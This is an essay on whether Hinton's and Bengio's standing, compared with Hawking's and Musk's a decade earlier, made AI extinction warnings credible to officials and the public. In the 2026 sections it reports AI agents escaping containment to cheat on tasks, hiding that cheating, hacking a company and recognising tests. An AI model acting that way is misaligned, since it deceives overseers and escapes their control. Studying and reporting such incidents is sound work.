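Bengio told the senators about his new, shorter estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, and suggested that governments regulate four things: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how intelligent they are, and how much they can do in the world. He wanted urgent action in three areas:

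- licences and independent audits for developers, coordinated between countries
- much more research on AI safety
- research on defences against rogue AI, in secure laboratories under the oversight of several governments

Bengio said that good regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, though he didn't explain the figure, and that people who ignore the rules would remain a danger. He thought the organisations working on defences against rogue AI should be nonprofits, so that making money would not compete with protecting humanity. He also wanted several countries to take part, in case one of them stopped being a democracy.

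Blumenthal seems to have found the idea persuasive. He had read the written testimony beforehand, and his opening remarks called for an agency that would pay for research on "countermeasures" against out-of-control AI. Bengio had used that word and recommended that research, while the other two witnesses' opening statements concentrated on testing and recalls. Later Blumenthal asked Bengio about his plan for decentralised laboratories. The research proposal thus passed from a laureate's testimony into a senator's programme. The agency is harder to credit to Bengio, because Altman had recommended a licensing agency in May.

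Elsewhere Blumenthal used the testimony more loosely. He said that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years for AI that could help people make biological weapons, which is a different danger. Bengio replied that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it might take a couple of decades. Bengio's standing got him a respectful hearing, but Blumenthal still dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen," even though Bengio had signed the pause letter four months earlier.

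Hinton came into the record through Bengio. When Blumenthal asked about releasing powerful models for anyone to download, Bengio quoted Hinton's question, "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison apt and talked about the biography of Robert Oppenheimer he was reading. Hinton's question is an argument by analogy and contains no technical information that an outsider would need from him.

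The other senators who spoke had different concerns. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wanted to protect workers, children, consumers and national security, and thought the true nightmare was a few companies controlling AI. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' earnings. The word "extinction" occurs twice in the spoken record, both times in Blumenthal's opening statement. Bengio spoke of losing control and of rogue AI.

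Hawley's account of the hearing also gave the warning little space. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023) describes his questions about big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad, subjects on which he already had firm opinions. Apparently, Bengio's presence gave another senator terms for discussing rogue AI but did not change Hawley's priorities.

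### What officials had already started

Some governments had considered the danger before either scientist's warning became famous. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, which began to change Bengio's mind, and more than a year and a half before Hinton left Google. For Britain, this rules out the strong version of the credibility explanation, in which officials dismissed the risk until the laureates spoke. However, the statement was only one sentence in a long strategy, and the risk received much more attention later, in a prime minister's speech and at an international summit.

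In October 2023 Sunak boasted that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other country, through a £100 million taskforce. His government had announced that money on 24 April, a week before the news of Hinton's resignation. At first it presented the taskforce largely as a way for Britain to build and adopt AI, and only later described it mainly as a safety project. The warnings cannot explain the funding, but they may help explain the later emphasis on safety.

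The company heads may also have influenced the government. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, three weeks after Hinton's resignation and six days before the CAIS statement. The statement issued after the meeting with Sunak listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Meeting the prime minister is a more direct way to influence him than giving an interview to the New York Times. But the executives had their own reasons to talk about such threats, and Sunak might have been slower to believe them if independent scientists had disagreed.

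The CAIS statement entered British policy discussions quickly. In a television interview in early June, Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on AI, explained what he thought the "letter writers" meant by existential risk. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit the same week. This timing is only weak evidence that the statement prompted the summit. Officials rarely conceive and announce an international summit within eight days, and Clifford was discussing the statement because an interviewer had asked about it.

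Hinton's resignation did bring him access in Washington. Royle (2023) reported on 4 May 2023, in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, Hinton's claim that the White House had sought his advice since he left Google. If so, officials had noticed him within three days. The evidence of access comes from Hinton himself, and it doesn't establish that a meeting followed or that anyone took his advice.

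On the same day, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that officials had described the meeting in advance as a frank discussion of near-term and long-term risks. That July, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. At the hearing, Blumenthal praised the commitments as a recognition of the urgency but called them unspecific and unenforceable. These events suggest that the administration was working mostly with the companies that could carry out what it asked.

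Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave other reasons for the president's concern when he spoke to the Associated Press in October 2023. He said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could clone a voice. Biden had also watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and found more to worry about. Reed's anecdote is no better evidence than any other public explanation, and the film cannot have started an effort that was already under way. But Reed had little reason to leave out a famous scientist if one had changed the president's mind.

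In May 2024, Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him too, and that he had advised them to consider a universal basic income because AI would take many ordinary jobs. Whether to adopt that policy is a question for economists and voters. If officials asked Hinton about it, his standing had led them to seek his advice well outside his expertise.

### Bengio's international report

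Bengio also took on an official role. In September 2023 the British government appointed him to the advisory board of its AI taskforce. In his October speech Sunak said he would propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. Like von der Leyen, he modelled the panel on the IPCC. At Bletchley the following week, the participating countries agreed that Bengio would lead the report.

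The British announcement described Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. This is better evidence that his standing mattered than any of the leaders' speeches, because governments had to choose one person and cited his credentials when they did. Countries that disagreed about AI needed a chair whose competence none of them could question, and a prizewinner with no job at a large technology company suited them well.

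Bengio's appointment came after Sunak had decided to hold a summit on extreme risks and had publicly proposed the report without naming a chair. Bengio's standing affected who would lead the work, and probably how many governments would accept it. It cannot explain why Sunak wanted the work done, unless Bengio's earlier warnings had influenced him. The prize alone did not decide the choice, since LeCun held it too, and officials planning a summit on AI safety had an obvious reason to prefer a laureate who thought safety was a problem.

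The job also changed what Bengio could say. An interim report came out in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report, and 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated its advisory panel. It summarised evidence and made no policy recommendations. It had to describe what a large and divided group of researchers believed, rather than Bengio's personal judgement.

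The International AI Safety Report treated loss of control as one risk among many, alongside fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and effects on jobs. It defined loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Contributors broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable of this, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Officials could see from the report that serious researchers worried about losing control of AI, but were far from agreeing with Bengio, who chaired it.

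The second edition appeared in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. It still found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also noted that models more often recognised when they were being tested, which makes tests less reliable. Experts remained divided. Over the two editions, Bengio's chairmanship put the question regularly on governments' agendas but did not give his own answer official approval.

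The credibility explanation works best for officials in this form: a respected scientist can make it normal for governments to ask about a danger, and can give civil servants a document they can cite without embarrassment. They then depend less on him, because they can cite the document's evidence and contributors instead.

### The two men in 2026

Officials continue to listen to both scientists. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that during the same gathering of world leaders, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected any push to regulate it. Bengio's standing could get him a hearing at the UN, but it had not won over the United States, which has the most important AI companies.

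Bengio's argument had also changed. He began *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* by saying that, in recent months, AI agents built by leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. In 2023 he had asked senators to prepare for a rogue AI that nobody had seen. Now his listeners could consider actual incidents, so they had less need to rely on his reputation.

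Hinton's most prominent ally in Congress has been Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. The two held a public event at Georgetown University in November 2025 about lost jobs and the lack of regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders introduced Hinton as a Nobel prizewinner and the "Godfather" of AI, and warned that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in controlling the planet. But Sanders was already interested in the subject when he went to Hinton, having begun his Senate investigation of AI several months before their discussion.

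The same pattern appeared in September 2026, when an unknown insider's resignation prompted Sanders to invite senators to a private briefing with Hinton. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The insider, Jacob Coxon, had previously worked at OpenAI and had just left Anthropic over concerns that neither company took the dangers seriously. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes from the invitation, in which Sanders pointed to a viral post by Coxon.

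Hinton attended on 16 September and said as he left that there was perhaps a year left to set limits, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026). Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, though as a campaigner he had an interest in saying so.

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted the briefing's guest list with the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums, where executives explained what rules they could accept. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Bengio took part in the December forum on "doomsday scenarios". But the article is fair about the result, since the United States had passed no general AI law comparable to Europe's in the three years after the forums.

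Other documents from 2026 cite Hinton or Bengio, usually as part of a longer argument. In a Senate speech on GovInfo, the government's document site, a senator mentioned "Nobel Prize winners like Dr. Geoffrey Hinton" after describing the worries of political scientists and military experts. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, mentions the 2023 pause letter and lists Musk, Bengio and Russell, in that order, among its signatories. The bill's supporters were also concerned about electricity prices, the environment and jobs. Common Dreams reported that in August Sanders cited calls for action from Bengio and from scientists at AI companies, after describing viruses designed with AI and OpenAI's loss of control of a model.

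In its letter to the companies, Sanders's office quoted Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's own promises to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous. It also complained of a technology that nobody could "fully understand, predict or control", which closely resembles a phrase in the pause letter that Bengio signed in 2023. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since these are ordinary words. If Sanders's staff did borrow the phrase, they saw no need to mention who had signed the pause letter.

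Because so many of these references come from Sanders, they don't show how Congress as a whole regards the two scientists. Hawley had asked about workers and supply chains in 2023, but by September 2026 he was chairing a hearing where the witness, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke about superintelligence. In his opening statement, Kokotajlo (2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) estimated a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He told the senators that he had resigned partly so he could speak more freely, a reason similar to the one Hinton had given three years earlier. Unlike Hinton, he had been employed to forecast the future of AI.

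## Why Hawking and Musk were heard differently in 2014 and 2015

Guterres and Sunak both said that a warning from the people who build AI deserved attention. A rough test of that is how people treated a similar warning from outside the field. In 2014 and 2015 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, said that AI could end humanity. Many AI researchers rejected the warning, and some journalists objected to who was giving it. But newspapers covered both men eagerly, and their critics complained that they were getting too much attention. The popular account, that everyone dismissed the two men because they weren't AI researchers, is therefore only half right.

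### The warnings of 2014

In May 2014 Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superintelligence, to publish a warning in The Independent. In the article, *Stephen Hawking*, they wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. A machine smarter than people could then keep improving its own design, as Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could. They compared humanity's response to AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on.

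Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell was an AI insider who had co-written a standard textbook in the field, but the newspaper put only Hawking's name in the headline.

The article complained that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes researched the problem, and asked only that everyone consider what they could do to improve the odds. One of the four was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board, as the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced that week, but the newspaper's notes on the authors didn't mention this. The interest was small, but readers could reasonably have wanted to know about it.

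Musk was blunter. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI could be our biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes him comparing AI to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. Musk also asked for an international regulatory framework, a more definite proposal than anything in Hawking's article, but the headline used the demon comparison instead.

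Hawking's most famous warning came almost by accident on 2 December, when a BBC interviewer asked about his new communication software, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that simple AI had been very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. He had made the same argument with co-authors in May, but this time he spoke alone and put it in one sentence.

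Four days later, Agence France-Presse (AFP) published other experts' opinions in *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014). The experts were divided, mostly by profession. The philosopher Bostrom agreed that machines would eventually bring existential risks. So did the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out because she had been giving the same warning for years. The specialists in AI and computing were more skeptical. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said no data supported it. Mathieu Lafourcade found it a little apocalyptic. Tony Cohn did not expect full AI in his lifetime, and Allan Tucker thought the best robots of the day were far from it.

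Cerqui's reaction suggests that Hawking's standing as a famous physicist made the worry sound more scientific, at least to an anthropologist, but people who worked on AI considered him an amateur.

### The open letter and Musk's money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute tried to bring AI researchers into the discussion. It invited about 70 of them to a three-day meeting in Puerto Rico and kept reporters away so that participants could speak freely. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more research on making AI do "what we want" and pointed to an attached list of possible projects. They did not ask for regulation or mention extinction.

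Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the letter, as did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who later became one of the best-known sceptics. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scholarly society, printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it had nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of many AAAI Fellows, according to an editor's note. The signatures show that AI safety was already a respectable research topic among the people who built AI, as long as it wasn't described in Musk's language of demons. They don't show that the field shared Hawking's fear, since a researcher who thought extinction impossible could sign without hesitation.

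Reporters still led with the celebrities. AFP's story, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), began with Hawking, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Musk. On the institute's current list, Hawking is 46th, Tallinn 36th and Musk 37th, while LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are 11th, 12th and 13th. AFP referred to the AI researchers only as some of the top minds from various universities and companies. The three future laureates may have signed after the story appeared, but reporters could have named other AI researchers. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published the day before AFP's story, began its list of names with Russell and the president of AAAI.

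On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended. According to CSER (2015), most of it would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to fields such as law and economics. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk explained the gift by deferring to the field: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them. He evidently understood that their names would persuade people in a way his own would not.

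The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the money paid for 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how people could keep control of autonomous weapons. It also paid for joint research at CSER and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, with help from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term problem of machines smarter than people. Hawking and his co-authors had asked for more research in May 2014, and rich donors, rather than governments, funded it within about a year.

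### The complaint about "non-AI researchers"

The best-known attack on the coverage, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out in the same week as the letter. It criticized reporters for repeatedly quoting "the same non-AI researchers", Musk and Hawking, on a subject that was neither man's specialty. Their fame and intelligence made what they said sound true. BBC and CNET stories about the letter quoted none of the researchers who had helped write it.

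The writer did talk to some of them. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter, said that it was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press. He said an AI takeover was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but a takeover.

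This is direct evidence that the speaker's field mattered to at least one journalist in 2015, as the credibility explanation predicts. But the writer also had a reason to doubt the warning that didn't depend on who gave it. Selman thought that people who feared runaway superintelligence confused what is possible in principle with what anyone can build, because many computing problems get harder so quickly as they grow that more hardware barely helps. A machine that tried to improve itself might therefore soon get stuck.

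The article was weaker on how many researchers were worried, because its writer called them an extreme minority without giving a count. After Musk announced his gift, the writer added an update admitting that the article might have underplayed how much the institute cared about superintelligence.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the most memorable objection in an interview the following month. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* emphasizes this experience. Its headline promises the opinion of "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", and the article describes Musk and Hawking as not intimately familiar with the technology.

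Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that lost jobs were a bigger worry.

Ng gave a technical reason for expecting a long wait. Translation programs had processed far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that AI would need new ideas to match it. This was a good inference from the systems of 2015, and Ng was much better placed than Hawking to make it.

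The Mars comparison is less convincing because it works only if the danger is very far off and would arrive slowly enough for people to deal with it once they noticed. Martian settlers would see their cities filling up for decades. A machine that could redesign itself might give much less warning, which was the point of Hawking and Russell's article. Ng also spoke of software becoming sentient or turning evil, while Hawking and Russell were worried about control. A system could pursue a goal that its designers described badly without being conscious or malicious.

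Ng had an interest too, since he was building AI for a company that sold it. Like the nuclear engineers Cornelia Dean described, he could have been sincere and still have found it easy to believe reassuring claims. Other insiders disagreed with him. The interviewer mentioned that Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

Ng was still using the comparison in March 2016, though he told a San Francisco conference that he did not object to other people forming committees to study the question, as long as he did not have to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

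The critics made two arguments: that Musk and Hawking were the wrong people to ask, and that the danger was too far in the future to matter. The idea that Hinton and Bengio's standing made the risk credible addresses only the first. If the main obstacle was the distance of the danger, an equally alarmed AI researcher would have met the same scepticism in 2014 or 2015, and ChatGPT would explain more of the change by 2023 than Hinton's warnings would.

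The insiders' record on timing soon began to look worse. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, recalls that leading researchers expected to wait another decade for a machine that could beat a professional at the board game Go. Two weeks before DeepMind unveiled one in January 2016, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. This surprise weakens the argument that people should ignore Musk because AI's builders knew how fast it was moving, though it does not show that superintelligence is near.

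### Alexander's list

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered the complaint about non-experts by naming some experts. He remembered that when he first got interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke up, the objection became that the believers were famous but weren't real AI researchers.

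Alexander looked for professors with highly cited papers, or respected scientists in industry, who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or its early arrival. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton had said that advanced AIs would not be under our control. Alexander also added Irving Good and Alan Turing, who had expected machines to take control at some stage.

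Alexander's list, which doesn't include Hinton or Bengio, refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. It can't show how common the worry was, because he chose people who held that view. Some of his examples are also weak. Hans Moravec expected machines to replace us but welcomed them as our heirs, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had only called Russell's concerns reasonable.

Alexander also argued that the two sides hardly disagreed about what to do. Both the sceptics and the people who were worried thought that a few bright people might start work on the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban research. Even LeCun had written that an AI uprising, however unlikely and distant, deserved some thought and precautionary guidelines. Alexander thought they mainly disagreed about when to begin. People who expected AI to improve gradually could wait for a problem to appear, while people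 who thought it might suddenly leap ahead wanted the research finished before it did.

This is a fair account of what each side was asking for in 2015, though it makes the dispute sound milder than it was. Ganascia thought that Hawking had no evidence, not that he was right but a little early.

Few newspaper readers would have recognised anybody on Alexander's list except Turing. In 2015 few people were both well known to readers and expert in AI, and reporters who wanted a big name chose Hawking. By 2023 the "godfather" label let reporters present one person as both famous and expert.

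### Who changed the public picture of AI

Hawking and Musk may have changed which dangers people associated with AI. Neri and Cozman collected Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to see when users began to connect AI with risk, and which risks they had in mind. They used the social amplification of risk, a theory from the 1980s according to which people learn about most dangers through others, such as journalists, scientists and campaigners, who can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass the news on. The public reaction can then have consequences far beyond the original harm, including new laws and lost trust.

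The theory's usual examples begin with an accident, such as a reactor failure. Neri and Cozman found that the public image of AI risk came from statements by prominent people, not from a disaster. That image was mostly about existential risk, which became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Musk's talk at MIT and Hawking's BBC interview both took place in that quarter. The researchers counted new institutes and companies and a White House policy initiative among the later consequences.

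The method is limited because Twitter users are not typical of the public and the researchers did not trace how the message passed between accounts. They also can't separate the effects of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book, which came out the same year. But the timing suggests that fame alone was not enough. Hawking was just as famous in May, when he published a careful article with three co-authors, as in December, when he gave the BBC one frightening sentence.

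Hawking and Musk got plenty of attention, contrary to the popular account, and this annoyed people who knew more about AI. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described the media as "buzzing" with their concerns. But most of the AI researchers whom reporters called for comment did not agree with them. The subject had been famous for eight years by 2023, so if Hinton and Bengio added anything new, it would have been acceptance by insiders.

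### The official reports of 2016

Officials had also heard the warning. A British parliamentary committee and the White House both mentioned it in long reports on AI published in October 2016.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes the May 2014 article in a passage on whether anyone will ever build artificial general intelligence. The committee attributed the quotation to "Professor Stephen Hawking and others". Russell, the only AI researcher among the four who wrote the article, is named only in the footnote.

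Hawking does not seem to have prompted the inquiry. The committee wrote that it took up the subject because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It opened the inquiry in March 2016, the month DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players, and called that victory a watershed. In its summary, the committee focused on bias, transparency, jobs and digital skills, and recommended a standing commission on AI. The acting chair, Tania Mathias, said it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

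The 2014 warnings may have reached the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee by a less direct route. Its members also wanted ways to check that AI systems work as intended and do not behave unpredictably, much as the 2015 letter had recommended. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint written submission from CSER, the Future of Life Institute, Bostrom's institute and a related project. Musk had not persuaded AI researchers that they were summoning a demon, but his money had gone to three of these four groups and helped to pay for people who could write to parliament in more measured language.

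The White House report was more dismissive. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, quotes the passage. Officials described a future in which superintelligent machines leave humanity "extinct at worst", and said that some "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to such fears. They contrasted this with the more positive view of "many researchers", who expected AI to work as a helper and teammate. They concluded that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

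This passage fits the credibility explanation very well. Officials attributed the fear to businesspeople and the hope to scientists, and they sided with the scientists. They overlooked Russell, who had been giving the warning for two years, and Hinton, who had told the New Yorker in 2015 that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. But the officials also saw a wide gap between the narrow AI of 2016 and general AI, and they thought the right policies for the next few years would be much the same whether or not the fears were justified. Both of these reasons would have applied equally to a warning from a Turing Award winner.

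The sociologist Vassilis Galanos thought officials had listened to the celebrities too much. His *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019) traces how their statements reached government documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union between 2014 and 2018. He calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with real authority in one field who extend it to another, and recommends that governments consult AI experts instead of leaving them out of the debate. His complaint is less fair to the British committee, which took evidence from a representative of AAAI and visited DeepMind. The celebrities' influence was also limited. In both 2016 reports, officials mentioned the danger but gave most of their attention to other things.

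### Comparing the two episodes

The table sets out how the two episodes differed on five points that could have affected how people received the warnings.

| | 2014–2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's field | Physics and business, though Russell co-wrote Hawking's article | Neural networks |
| Speaker's interest | Hawking advised a risk institute. Musk's car company used AI, and he helped to found OpenAI in 2015 | Hinton had left Google. Bengio wanted more public funding for AI research |
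| What AI could visibly do | Siri, early self-driving cars, a win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try |
| Response of prominent AI researchers | Most of those quoted thought the danger remote | An open split, with laureates on both sides |
| Request | More research. Musk also wanted international regulation | A six-month pause, then a "global priority". Bengio also wanted licences |

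Musk's interests are the hardest to judge. According to Metz, Musk had dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house in November 2014, where a group from Facebook that included LeCun tried to talk him out of his fears. A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who might work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Because he needed AI for his business, a listener could have thought he was speaking against his own interest when he called it dangerous. But Musk went on to help found a laboratory that promised to build superintelligence safely, and he later started a company to connect brains to computers, an idea he had proposed as a way for people to live alongside superintelligence. A listener could therefore also have taken his warning as promotion for his own ventures.

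Asking for less does not seem to have made a warning more acceptable. Hawking's group asked for very little, which should have made it easy for officials to agree, while the pause letter asked for something that most governments and companies would not consider. Yet the group's warning was not better received.

The two episodes differ on all five factors, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Suppose one historian believes that only the speaker's field affects how people receive a warning, and another believes that only the visible power of AI does. Scepticism in 2014 and a better reception in 2023 are equally likely under either theory, so the comparison gives us no reason to prefer one. Even if each factor could take only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these episodes cover only two of them.

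The Future of Life Institute published both the 2015 letter and the 2023 pause letter, and Musk signed both. The earlier warnings may partly explain why the 2023 warnings were better received.

### Cases in between

To decide between the two historians' explanations, we would need an AI expert who gave the warning when AI still looked weak, or an outsider who gave it after ChatGPT. There are rough examples of both.

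Russell was already an AI expert in 2014 and made much the same argument then as in 2023, but The Independent put Hawking in its headline, the British committee counted Russell among the "others", and the White House attributed the fear to industry leaders. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee invited him to testify about the risk. Neither his profession nor his basic argument had changed, so something else must explain why he was taken more seriously. One possible cause is ChatGPT, and another is that Hinton and Bengio had made his position respectable. The second would support a different form of the credibility explanation, in which their standing helped other people to be heard.

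Hinton and Bengio are a weaker example. They signed the 2015 letter, and few people noticed. By 2023 they had won a Turing Award, but their message was also far more alarming and AI was much more powerful, so this comparison doesn't show how much the prize mattered either.

Musk, an outsider to the field, was still warning about AI in the spring of 2023, but the Associated Press thought that insiders such as Hinton were getting particular attention. Both men were speaking in the same months about the same technology, so the power of AI cannot explain that difference. This is only one news agency's impression, and people had other reasons to distrust Musk, including his history with OpenAI. Still, it is better evidence for the credibility explanation than the contrast between 2014 and 2023.

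These cases suggest that an insider's standing made little difference while AI looked weak and some difference once it looked strong. Ng's move from the Mars comparison to an open mind in 2023 also fits this pattern, since he attributed it to rapid progress in AI. Many others in the industry remained dismissive. In June 2023, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the talk of doom "an absurd use of our time," according to a magazine article excerpted by The Living Library.

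The subject had also become easier to discuss before Hinton and Bengio took it up. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, told Metz that people could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". In the same article Etzioni said that worrying about superintelligence was still "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, and that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Five years before Hinton left Google, the worry was already respectable in Oxford, but most of his fellow AI scientists were still unconvinced.

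## Surveys and experiments on whether expert warnings persuade the public

By April 2023 Hawking and Musk had been warning about dangerous AI for almost nine years, but most Americans worried little about it. That month Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to match the population. It estimated that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, which ranked below asteroids.

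About 22 percent of respondents, though, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would wipe out humanity within 50 years, and 67 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Half supported a pause on some AI research, and a quarter opposed one. The pollsters had told them only that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and that others did not, so the support didn't depend on hearing Bengio's name. The poll was also taken before the news of Hinton's resignation came out.

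### What changed after the warnings

Rethink Priorities later asked Americans about the CAIS statement, and 59 percent agreed with it while 26 percent disagreed. We can't credit that majority to the signatories, because nobody had polled the statement before they signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports higher agreement, 70 percent, in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. YouGov ran that poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

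*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) describes a follow-up by Rethink Priorities in which a new sample explained their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. One respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later", and another could not get Siri to take dictation reliably.

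None of the eight themes Moss and Sleegers list concerns who signed the statement. A warning from Hinton could reasonably have changed the minds of people who thought AI was too weak to matter, since that is a question about capabilities. It should have had less influence on people who cared more about climate change.

The best evidence on how opinion changed over time comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks. It asks about 300 Americans at a time to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI without prompting. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives five results.

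| Survey | Share naming AI | Some events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4, the pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | Hinton's resignation, the CAIS statement, the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | Hinton's Nobel Prize, the call to ban superintelligence |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | AI agents escaping from tests |

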